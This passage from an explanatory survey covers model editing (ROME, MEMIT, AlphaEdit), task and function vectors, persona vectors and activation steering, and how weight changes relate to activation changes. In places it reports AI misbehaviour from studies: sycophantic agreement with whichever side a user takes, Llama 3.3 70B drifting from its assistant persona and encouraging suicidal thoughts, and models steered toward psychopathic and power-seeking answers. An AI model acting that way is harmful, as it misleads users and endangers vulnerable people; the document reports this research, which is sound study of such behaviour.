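Fine-tuning tended either to change the neighbours too or to fail on the paraphrases, and ROME largely avoided both problems. The results also bear on which version of the memory view is right, because editing a handful of neurons, as Dai and colleagues proposed, barely worked here, while treating the whole matrix as the memory worked well. The comparison is imperfect, because Dai and colleagues designed their method for BERT and Meng and colleagues ran it with default settings.

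Some edits affected the model's output even when the prompt was not directly about the edited fact. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. Other edits caused subtler errors. After an edit named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. This fits ROME's assumption that the subject is the lookup key, but a person who learned the fact would expect both answers to change.

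### Thousands of edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that ROME began to degrade at 32 edits on GPT-J. Their method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads the edits over several layers.

MEMIT also starts with activations, using gradient descent to find a vector for each fact that makes the model give the new answer when added to the residual stream at layer 8. It then changes the output projections of layers 3 to 8 in order, so that together they supply this vector. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

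Within a layer, the new keys form a matrix $K_1$, and $R$ contains the differences between the desired and current outputs. The change to the weights is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ plays the role of $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old memories. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force the new values to be exact. If we apply this formula to the two-neuron example with $C_0 = C$, the key (1, 0) returns (½, ½), halfway between the old value and the new one, and (1, 1) is again unaffected. MEMIT gives up some precision on each fact so that thousands can share a matrix.

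After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. Prompts about neighbouring subjects kept their original answers in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, roughly the same as choosing between the old and new answers at random.

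These results fit the idea that MLP output projections work as associative memories. But all these scores only compare the probabilities of two candidate answers to short prompts, and later studies have used harder tests.

### Spilling over to the rest of the subject

CounterFact's neighbour test changes the subject and keeps the relation, so it doesn't check whether an edit damages other facts about the same subject. There is reason to expect such damage. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at "Needle" are identical in "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by". The edited layer returns the same $v_*$ for both prompts, and later layers must produce "Paris" for the first but not the second.

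ROME and MEMIT edits often change a model's answers about other properties of the same subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited three newer models of 7 to 9 billion weights. When they asked a MEMIT-edited model about a different property of the subject, it rated the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before the edit. For ROME, the figure was 51% to 67%. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, MEMIT's figure was only 18% to 21%, not far above the unedited models' 10% to 16%. The edits are therefore much more specific to the subject than to the relation.

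At least some of the spillover comes from how the editing methods choose the activation vector to insert, not from storing it in a matrix. ROME, MEMIT and most of their successors find this vector by gradient descent with very large steps, and Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vectors are far longer than the model's normal activations. Using smaller steps brought the vectors back into the normal range and reduced overfitting more than a method that other researchers had designed for that purpose.

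Negation causes a similar problem. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made thousands of factual edits to Llama 3 8B, such as changing Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, and then gave it prompts ending in "is not". After MEMIT edits, the model still produced the inserted answer in 69.4% of CounterFact cases and 87.0% of zsRE cases. When they instead inserted negated statements, such as "is not English", the model still produced the negated answer ("English") for 81.5% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts.

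Liu and colleagues conclude that editing builds a shortcut from the subject to the answer, much like an adversarial attack. Their evidence varies across datasets, though, and on a third one the inserted answer followed a negated prompt only 6.2% of the time. Interpreting the negation results also depends on how often unedited models answer as if the "not" were absent. Their other test avoids this problem by asking the model whether the edited statement is true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B completed CounterFact prompts with the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the same statements correctly only 37.3% of the time. If the edit had simply replaced the old fact with the new one, the model should have done well on both.

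### Scores when the model writes freely

The standard tests also made editing look easier than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, used six editing methods to insert the right answers, and let the model generate its replies freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

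Much of the gap comes from two features of the older tests. They gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer while testing the later ones, and they ignored any output beyond the length of the right answer. When Yang and colleagues let ROME-edited Llama 3 8B stop where it naturally would, its success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it or said something false, so the edit had changed the next few words without making the model reliable about the fact.

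Results were far worse when 1,000 edits were applied one after another, with ROME and MEMIT falling to 0.2% or less on all three models tested. MEMIT did better when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, as it was designed to, but still stayed below 30%.

### Why edits damage other knowledge

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, examined the internals of a small model to see what goes wrong. They invented 2,048 entities, arranged them in three circular orders, and trained a two-layer transformer on facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another. The model's activations formed rings that matched these orders, and the model could answer questions that combined relations it had never seen together.

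Edits with ROME distorted the rings. To measure this, the researchers recorded the distances between all pairs of entities in activation space before the edit ($D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$), and calculated

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Correcting a single fact that the model had learned wrongly lowered its recall of facts by about 22 percentage points on average. The greater the distortion, the greater the loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). False edits did little harm if the new answer was next to the old one on the ring, costing about 2 points, but an answer two places away cost about 67.

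The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Llama 3 8B, whose activations arrange the months of the year in a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Facts about the order of the months are especially tightly connected, so changing someone's birthplace may do less harm. Still, the result suggests that editing one key-value pair has wider effects because other facts depend on the same geometry.

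Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a related explanation. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure an edit's effect in direction $k$ by dividing the shift it causes, $c_k$, by the typical size of the activations in that direction:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

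Here $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for that direction and $n$ is the number of sampled activations. A shift that is trivial in a direction of large variation can exceed the normal range in a direction of small variation. As edits accumulated, higher values of $R_k$ were associated with lower editing success for ROME and MEMIT. $R_k$ and editing success would both change with the number of edits anyway, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

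AlphaEdit, a later editor in the same family, limits each change to directions that existing keys hardly use. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) came close to the method's original zsRE scores, with 99.6% against 99.8% on GPT-J. In tests by Ren and colleagues, 100 ROME edits reduced a reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics to almost zero, while 100 AlphaEdit edits left it nearly intact, so repeated editing need not cause this collapse. But a long series of AlphaEdit edits still roughly halved that model's accuracy on facts unrelated to the edits, from 15.5% to 8.0%.

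### Reasoning from an edited fact

If an edit changes where a model places Gazi University, it should also change the model's answer to which country the university is in. Ren and colleagues tested such consequences on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason step by step. After a single ROME edit, the model got 18% of them right. It often started from the new fact and then returned to the old one while reasoning. The unedited model got 42% right when given the new fact in the prompt.

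Ye and colleagues had more success. They asked ordinary chat models questions that depended on an edited fact and let them answer as they would for a user. ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the new fact, up from 6.4 before editing. More than half the answers got full marks and about a quarter got none, so the model usually used the new fact either properly or not at all. More capable models did better. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so it is hard to say how much of their disagreement is due to the models.

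When Qwen3.5 did answer correctly, it reasoned step by step in 81.3% of cases, first stating the edited fact and then drawing the consequence. Once stated, the new fact becomes part of the input for the text that follows, so the weight edit only has to supply one association, and the model works out the consequence as it generates the answer.

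## The view that behaviour is a state formed while the model runs

On this view, a prompt puts the model into a particular state, a pattern of activations, and that state determines what the model does next.

The main argument for this view is that one set of weights produces many behaviours. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told Llama 3 8B that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats, and asked each time whether it agreed. The model agreed 93% of the time on topics like this, whichever side it heard, when the prompt described a casual chat between friends. The figure was 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with one asking for an expert's honest assessment. The weights were the same in all three cases, so they can't explain the difference by themselves.

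This argument is sound but establishes little, because the prompts were different and so the activations had to differ somewhere. The activations explain more than the prompt does only if they contain a compact state that can replace the prompt, producing the same behaviour when a researcher copies it into another run of the model. The best evidence for such states comes from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

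### A task in a single vector

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model does this in two steps:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query, "Corn". The early layers turn the examples into one vector $\theta$, and the later layers apply it to the query.

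To test this, they ran the model on the examples with a different query, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector. The later layers had access to "Corn" and the vector, but not to the examples.

Across 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, using the vector in place of examples kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. When the vector conflicted with the prompt, the models tended to follow the vector. In one test, the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense, but the vector came from a task of adding "-ing", and the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. All the tasks were simple and had one-token answers.

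### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found similar vectors and traced them to a small number of attention heads. They first averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many prompts with examples of antonyms. When they added this average to the residual stream at layer 12 for a prompt with a new word and no examples, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

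The average contains much besides the task, so they looked for the parts that matter. They shuffled the answers within each prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on the unshuffled prompts, $\bar a^t$, and measured how much this helped:

$$\text{effect of head } a = P(\text{right answer} \mid a := \bar a^t) - P(\text{right answer})$$

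They averaged the effects over 18 tasks and kept the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of what those ten heads write, on average, when the prompt shows that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{top ten}} \bar a^t$$

The function vector reached 48.2% on antonyms, but Todd and colleagues added it at layer 9, so this isn't directly comparable with the 24.3%. In a direct comparison over six tasks, accuracy was 5.5% with nothing added, 9.5% with the plain average and 57.5% with the function vector. Function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

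The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continues 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time. Some vectors can also be added and subtracted. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, which GPT-J did 6% of the time with the combined vector and 45% of the time with ten examples.

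Function vectors consist entirely of attention output. Todd and colleagues searched only the attention heads, because attention moves information from the examples to the last token. Their method could not have found a contribution from an MLP, so the1 result is not evidence against MLPs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also ranks only heads, selecting them by how far their output on a task departs from its usual average.

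### When the state forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that three Gemma 3 models form a transferable representation of the task immediately before they need it, rather than building one up gradually and keeping it in place. The prompts alternated questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:". A vector from the colon just before an answer usually transferred the task to a prompt without examples, but vectors from the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break, almost never did. Within the network, the transferable state forms in the middle layers.

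Yet a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly, from any of these tokens, which of 14 tasks the prompt was about. Information about the task is present nearly everywhere, but in most places it isn't in a form that makes the model perform the task in another run. A classifier's success alone is therefore not enough to infer a state that produces the behaviour.

Some tasks don't fit into one vector. On two counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. When a prompt called for several tasks in a row, the vector at the colon typically covered only the first. Li and colleagues found that states for the later tasks form at the commas before each answer, though changing only the states at the commas didn't fully restore those tasks. For such tasks, the state seems to be spread over several tokens and to form again as the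 model writes.

### Traits and personas

A trait such as flattery has to last for a whole reply or conversation, which makes it a harder test of the activation view than one-word answers. Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, it needs only a description of the trait in plain language. It collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

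$$v_{\text{trait}} = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

Developers can measure how far new activations lie along this vector to monitor the trait, or use it as a steering vector.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to map 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, in three models of 27 to 70 billion weights. The characters varied most along an axis running from fantastical figures to roles close to the models' usual helpful-assistant persona. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this axis reduced such harmful replies. The model's position on the axis changed along with its behaviour during the conversation, while the weights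 stayed the same and so can't explain why the behaviour worsened.

A vector that changes a trait may change other things too. Buchan computed a direction against sycophancy from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations at layer 8. Adding it cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate regions of activation space, but the direction overlapped equally with both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also found separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, which diverge from about layer 10, and another for sycophantic praise. Steering at a later layer is not enough, because Buchan's direction was still not specific to sycophancy at layer 16.

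Whether a model refuses a request also depends on one or a few directions, according to earlier work cited in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026).

### Stable regions

Adding a fixed vector to activations is a crude intervention, yet models surprisingly still produce coherent text. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the layers pull activations towards certain regions, which they call attracting basins. Steering would then work by pushing an activation from one basin into another, where the later layers correct the remaining error.

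To find the basins, they took an activation $x$ and moved around a circle through it:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat x \cos\theta + u \sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$ and $u$ is a direction perpendicular to it. They passed every point on the circle through a few layers and measured how fast the output changed with the angle. The layers bring nearby points closer together, relative to their surroundings, where the output changes slowly, and spread them apart where it changes fast. Activations from real text lay in slow regions with fast regions between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one slow region.

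In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin, and the English one was the largest. Adding a vector from the average English activation to the average Chinese one often made the model continue English text in Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues chose the vector's strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text from outside Wikipedia, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, against 74.8% with the tuned fixed strength. Choosing the strength by testing the results would have given 82.4%.

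The gain is small, but it is some evidence that the basins matter, because their positions predicted how strongly to steer. Language is also an unusually easy case, since the script of a single token shows whether the steering worked. It is not yet known whether traits such as sycophancy also have basins.

### A vector that works may not be the model's own state

If a function vector recreates the state that examples normally produce, it should work when it is about as long as the change that examples make to the activations. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. They measured how much the activations at the last token differed between prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled answers. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the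 typical difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

For comparison, Shih and colleagues copied the activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the chosen layer and every later layer. The full-size function vectors produced 54% and 82% of the gain from this copying. Vectors scaled down to natural size produced less than 2%, as did copying the natural activation at the chosen layer alone. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same very large size worked about as well as the function vector, so its effect there wasn't specific to the task.

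This seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who copied natural activations at one layer and recovered most of the accuracy. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Hendel and colleagues picked the layer where copying worked best, while Shih and colleagues picked settings where the function vector worked well, which were early in the network, where the natural state may not have formed yet. Either way, successful steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but showing that the model normally uses that direction requires a further test.

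Shih and colleagues also give an example of activations that pass such a test. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on a puzzle in which each move changes a state, and had it write down the state after every move. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations at one token without changing the written token. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next state followed from the flipped bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had altered what the model was computing from rather than just favouring one answer. However, the model had learned to write its state down, and models may not work this way on ordinary tasks.

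### The reply from the memory view

Supporters of the memory view can accept all of these results and reply that an activation does nothing by itself, because some weights have to produce it and others have to use it.

A single function vector $v$ for antonyms can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". If adding $v$ were enough to do this, adding it twice would return us to the starting point, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore be doing something nonlinear with $v$.

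A small example shows how an MLP could do this. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers: word (1 for "big", −1 for "small") and task (1 for antonyms, 0 for no task). The MLP has two neurons, with activations $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{word} + \text{task} - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\text{word} + \text{task} - 1)$. Their columns in the output projection are (−2, 0) and (2, 0).

| Residual stream before the MLP | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | MLP adds | Word afterwards |
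|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big", no task (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | "big" |
| "big", antonyms (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (−2, 0) | "small" |
| "small", no task (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | "small" |
| "small", antonyms (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | "big" |

The task vector is (0, 1). It makes the model give antonyms, but the antonyms come from the weights. If we added the vector after this layer, it would have no effect. Todd and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models, where function vectors had almost no effect in late layers. They conclude that these vectors activate components in the middle layers that carry out the task.

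One function vector made GPT-J name the right capital for 83.2% of countries. The vector is the same for every country, so the link between France and Paris almost certainly comes from the weights.

It is less clear that these weights are in MLPs. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, used gradient descent to find the best vector for each task, then looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that respond to it. They passed the vector through the value and output matrices of all the later attention heads and replaced the original vector with the sum of the results. This restored much of the vector's benefit, while the same kind of reconstruction with MLPs restored much less.

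Such a test could understate the role of MLPs. In the example above, the vector (0, 1) without a word leaves both neurons at zero, even though the MLP produces the whole effect once a word is present. The role of MLPs also depends on the layer where the vector is added. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector trained to improve reasoning, when added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, acted through the last MLP and the final matrix and largely bypassed attention. MLPs may also create the basins, since Finlayson and colleagues attribute the error correction mainly to them.

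### What survives the reply

The reply doesn't refute the claim that activations select which behaviour the model shows. In the example, someone who knew every weight would still need the task number to predict whether the model would output "big" or "small" when given "big". Where a single vector can replace ten examples, it also describes what the prompt did much more briefly than a list of all the weights involved.

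Activations can also carry information that the weights never contained. When Shih and colleagues gave models examples whose answer labels had new meanings, the models followed the new mapping. Training had not stored that mapping, so the models had to carry it in their activations during the run. Some researchers still prefer to describe the effect of a prompt as a temporary change to the weights.

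The activation view is weakest at explaining a model's defaults. Lu and colleagues can measure how far a conversation has moved from the assistant persona, but that doesn't explain why the model starts there when nobody has asked it to play a role. Developers produce this default by further training, which changes the weights. In the one model where they could check, Lu and colleagues fed the trained model's responses to the version from before that training and found nearly the same persona directions. The further training therefore seems to have set the model's starting point among characters it could already represent.

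## The view that weight changes and activation changes are often the same change

On the third view, training a persona into a model's weights and steering towards it at run time are often the same change described in two ways. A weight affects the model's output only through the activations it helps produce, so every weight change is also an activation change. An engineer can also rewrite many activation changes as weight changes, though how well this works depends mainly on whether the activation change is the same for every input.

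### A fixed vector is a change of bias

Some layers end by adding a bias, a list of learned numbers that is the same for every input. Let $W$ be an output projection, $c$ its bias and $m$ the hidden activations that enter it. Adding a steering vector $v$ to the layer's output gives

$$(Wm + c) + v = Wm + (c + v)$$

The left side is a steered model, and the right side is an unsteered model with a different bias. Their outputs are exactly equal for every input. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to put steering, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer into one formula, in which changing the weights adds $\Delta W\,m$ to the output and changing the bias adds $\Delta c$.

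A bias acts at every token, so the identity doesn't cover interventions at a single token, such as when Hendel and colleagues overwrote the residual stream at the last arrow. The identity also requires the model to have a bias, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, point out that models such as Llama and Gemma have none. A developer could add one, but in general can't fold the vector $v$ into the existing matrix $W$, because doubling $m$ doubles $Wm$, while $v$ has to stay the same.

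### Removing a direction

Suppose a vector $d$ of length one represents formal tone. To remove the tone from an activation $h$, we subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $d$, which leaves $h - d(d^\top h)$. If $h$ is the output of a linear layer, $Wm$, this becomes

$$Wm - d\,(d^\top W m) = (I - dd^\top)\,W m$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Replacing $W$ with $(I - dd^\top)W$ therefore has the same effect as removing the direction on every run.

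The small MLP from earlier had output columns (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 5). If the second number in the stream represents tone, then $d$ is (0, 1), and the edited columns are (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). For the input (2, 1), the original layer writes (3, 6) and the edited one writes (3, 0), which is the same output with the tone removed. The amount removed varies with the input, but the identity still holds because that amount is always proportional to what the layer wrote.

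Editing one matrix removes a direction only from what that layer writes. Removing it from the whole residual stream requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list these as the token vectors, the attention outputs and the MLP output projections. The weight edit also matches the activation edit exactly only if the matrix writes straight to the stream. Gemma rescales the MLP's output first, so the match is no longer exact there.

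Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens a direction instead of removing it. Glass and colleagues used this to build a direction for brevity into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they asked for a brief summary, the average reply fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After they fine-tuned the edited models on a general dataset, three still gave brief replies. The edit had shortened Qwen3-14B's replies from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, but fine-tuning brought them back up to 26.8. SOLAR-10.7B lost the effect completely.

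Yet across all the experiments, which included a second behaviour, further training reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. A model could regain its old behaviour with the edit still in place, presumably because training changed something else.

### An adapter that follows a rule

The smallest LoRA adapter for an output projection adds a rank-one matrix $ba^\top$:

$$(W + ba^\top)\,m = Wm + (a \cdot m)\,b$$

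The adapter always pushes the stream along $b$, and $a \cdot m$ determines how far. Suppose adding $b$ makes the model more cautious, and $a$ has a 2 for one hidden neuron and 0 for all the others. If that neuron's activation is 1 on every token, $a \cdot m$ is always 2, and the adapter does the same thing as adding the fixed vector $2b$. If the activation is 1 on medical text and 0 elsewhere, the adapter makes the model more cautious only on medical text.

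No fixed vector can copy the medical adapter, because it would have to equal both $2b$ and zero. The closest one, measured by squared error, is the average of what the adapter adds. If one token in ten is medical, that is $0.2b$:

| What is added to the stream | Medical token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter whose neuron is always active | $2b$ | $2b$ |
| Adapter whose neuron is active on medical text | $2b$ | 0 |
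| Best fixed copy of the medical adapter | $0.2b$ | $0.2b$ |

The copy is a tenth as strong as it should be on medical text, and it slightly affects all other text. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) also averages over inputs when translating LoRA adapters into steering vectors.

A program could instead read $m$ at each token, compute $a \cdot m$ and add that multiple of $b$. This would copy the medical adapter exactly, but the program would have to contain the adapter's parameters, $a$ and $b$. Adding $\Delta W\,m$ at run time reproduces any weight change $\Delta W$ in the same way. If an activation change can be any function of the activations, the equivalence is true but barely informative. A more interesting question is how often a fixed vector is enough.

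### When a fixed vector is enough

Xu and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At one layer of each model, they separately trained a direct change to the weights, a LoRA adapter and a fixed vector, all with the same training objective. The fourth method was an untrained vector, calculated as a difference of averages like a persona vector. They measured psychopathic answers to a personality questionnaire (in percent) and power-seeking (scored from 0 to 4 by another language model).

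| | Gemma, psychopathy | Gemma, power-seeking | Qwen, psychopathy | Qwen, power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 1.87 | 50 | 2.24 |
| Direct weight change | 100 | 3.50 | 97 | 3.53 |
| LoRA adapter | 100 | 3.41 | 99 | 3.05 |
| Trained vector | 97 | 3.30 | 97 | 3.58 |
| Average-difference vector | 53 | 2.95 | 55 | 3.17 |

The trained vector did about as well as the weight changes, while the untrained one barely affected the questionnaire answers. The method used to find the change mattered more here than whether it was in the weights or the activations. But these tests require the behaviour on every prompt, and a fixed vector should be enough for that. A test that required caution only about medicine would favour the adapter.

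They also multiplied each change by a range of factors to see how the models responded. They measured a model's preference for a behaviour by comparing an answer $A_+$ that shows it with a matching answer $A_-$ that doesn't:

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_+ \mid q)}{P(A_- \mid q)}$$

where $q$ is the prompt. For all three kinds of trained change, preference at first rose in proportion to the factor and then levelled off. Their measure of whether the model could still write a valid answer was highest with little or no change and fell as the factor grew in either direction.

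Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that normal activations occupy a limited region, and that a strong push of any kind moves them out of it. Curves based on this assumption fitted the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most cases. But the formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers and could fit many smooth curves, so the good fit only weakly supports the explanation. The three changes could also produce similar curves but have different effects on individual prompts.

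### Steering and fine-tuning in a gated MLP

So far the change has come after a linear layer. If we steer the input to an MLP instead, the vector passes through the nonlinearity, and the comparison with fine-tuning holds only approximately. Adila and colleagues work it out for the gated MLP, $W_d\,(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h)$. Let $g = W_g h$ and $u = W_u h$, so that the hidden activation is $m = \phi(g) \odot u$. A small change $\Delta h$ to the MLP's input changes its output by approximately

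$$W_d\left[\phi'(g) \odot u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\right]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. Small changes to the three matrices change the output by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\left[\phi'(g) \odot u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\right]$$

The bracketed expressions have the same form. The remaining term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, comes from the output projection. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering can account for this term when applied after the MLP but not before it.

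A model with a single number at each step shows how useful this kind of match is. If all three matrices equal 1 and $\phi$ is ReLU, a positive input $h$ gives the output $h^2$.

| Change | Output for $h = 2$ (originally 4) | Output for $h = 4$ (originally 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the MLP's input | 4.41 | 16.81 |
| Raise $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 0.05 | 4.41 | 17.64 |
| Raise $W_d$ by 0.1 | 4.40 | 17.60 |
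| Add 0.4 to the MLP's output | 4.40 | 16.40 |

All four changes have the same effect at $h = 2$, but their effects differ at $h = 4$. Raising $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 0.05 is equivalent to adding $0.05h$ to the input, an amount that depends on $h$. In a real model, matching the brackets term by term requires a $\Delta h$ that satisfies both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. Often no such vector exists, and when one does, it generally changes from token to token.

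The formulas also assume small changes. If we add 2 to the input at $h = 2$, the approximation predicts that the output will rise by 8, but it actually rises by 12. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence may fail for large changes.

They then ask whether to steer the MLP's output alone or the whole residual stream after the model has added that output to it. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was 40% to 70% as large as the residual stream, depending on the layer. They argue that steering only the MLP's output would therefore miss much of what fine-tuning does, including its effect on attention. The percentages are weak evidence for this because they measure the size of the MLP's output, not its share of the change that fine-tuning makes. Adding a fixed vector in either place has the same effect, because the stream is a sum that includes the MLP's output. The choice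 matters only when the amount added depends on the adapter's input.

### A function that needs both

Adila and colleagues also prove that weight changes and steering can express different functions. They simplify a block to $x + W F(x)$, where $x$ is the stream, $F(x)$ is the hidden activation and $W$ is the output projection. Steering here means multiplying the block's result by a matrix, which is more flexible than adding a fixed vector. With both kinds of change, the block computes

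$$\hat g(x) = (I + \delta h)\,\big(x + (W + \delta W)\,F(x)\big)$$

Changing only the output projection ($\delta h = 0$) leaves the first $x$ unchanged. Steering alone ($\delta W = 0$) acts on the sum $x + W F(x)$, so it has to treat both terms in the same way. With both changes, the block can produce almost any linear combination of $x$ and $F(x)$.

Suppose the stream is a single number, $W = 1$, and $F$ is ReLU, so the block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. We want it to output the absolute value, which is 1 for both inputs. Changing the output projection gives $x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is −1 at $x = -1$ for every $\alpha$. Steering gives $\beta\,(x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$, which requires $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for the first input and $\beta = -1$ for the second, so no single $\beta$ works. Combining the two changes, with $\alpha = -2$ and $\beta = -1$, gives $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$,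 which is the absolute value.

The proof shows that changing one output projection is not interchangeable with applying a matrix to the stream just after it. But the proof keeps $F$ fixed, while fine-tuning a whole model also changes the input projections and the other layers, so the result doesn't show that steering can do things that full fine-tuning can't.

### How close steering comes to fine-tuning

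Adila and colleagues trained a small adapter after every block, which changes the stream from $h$ to $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$. The method trains at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. On six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, its average accuracy differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points across four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA did worse than the adapter on the two smallest models but better on Qwen 3 4B, where LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the steering adapter about 0.9 below.

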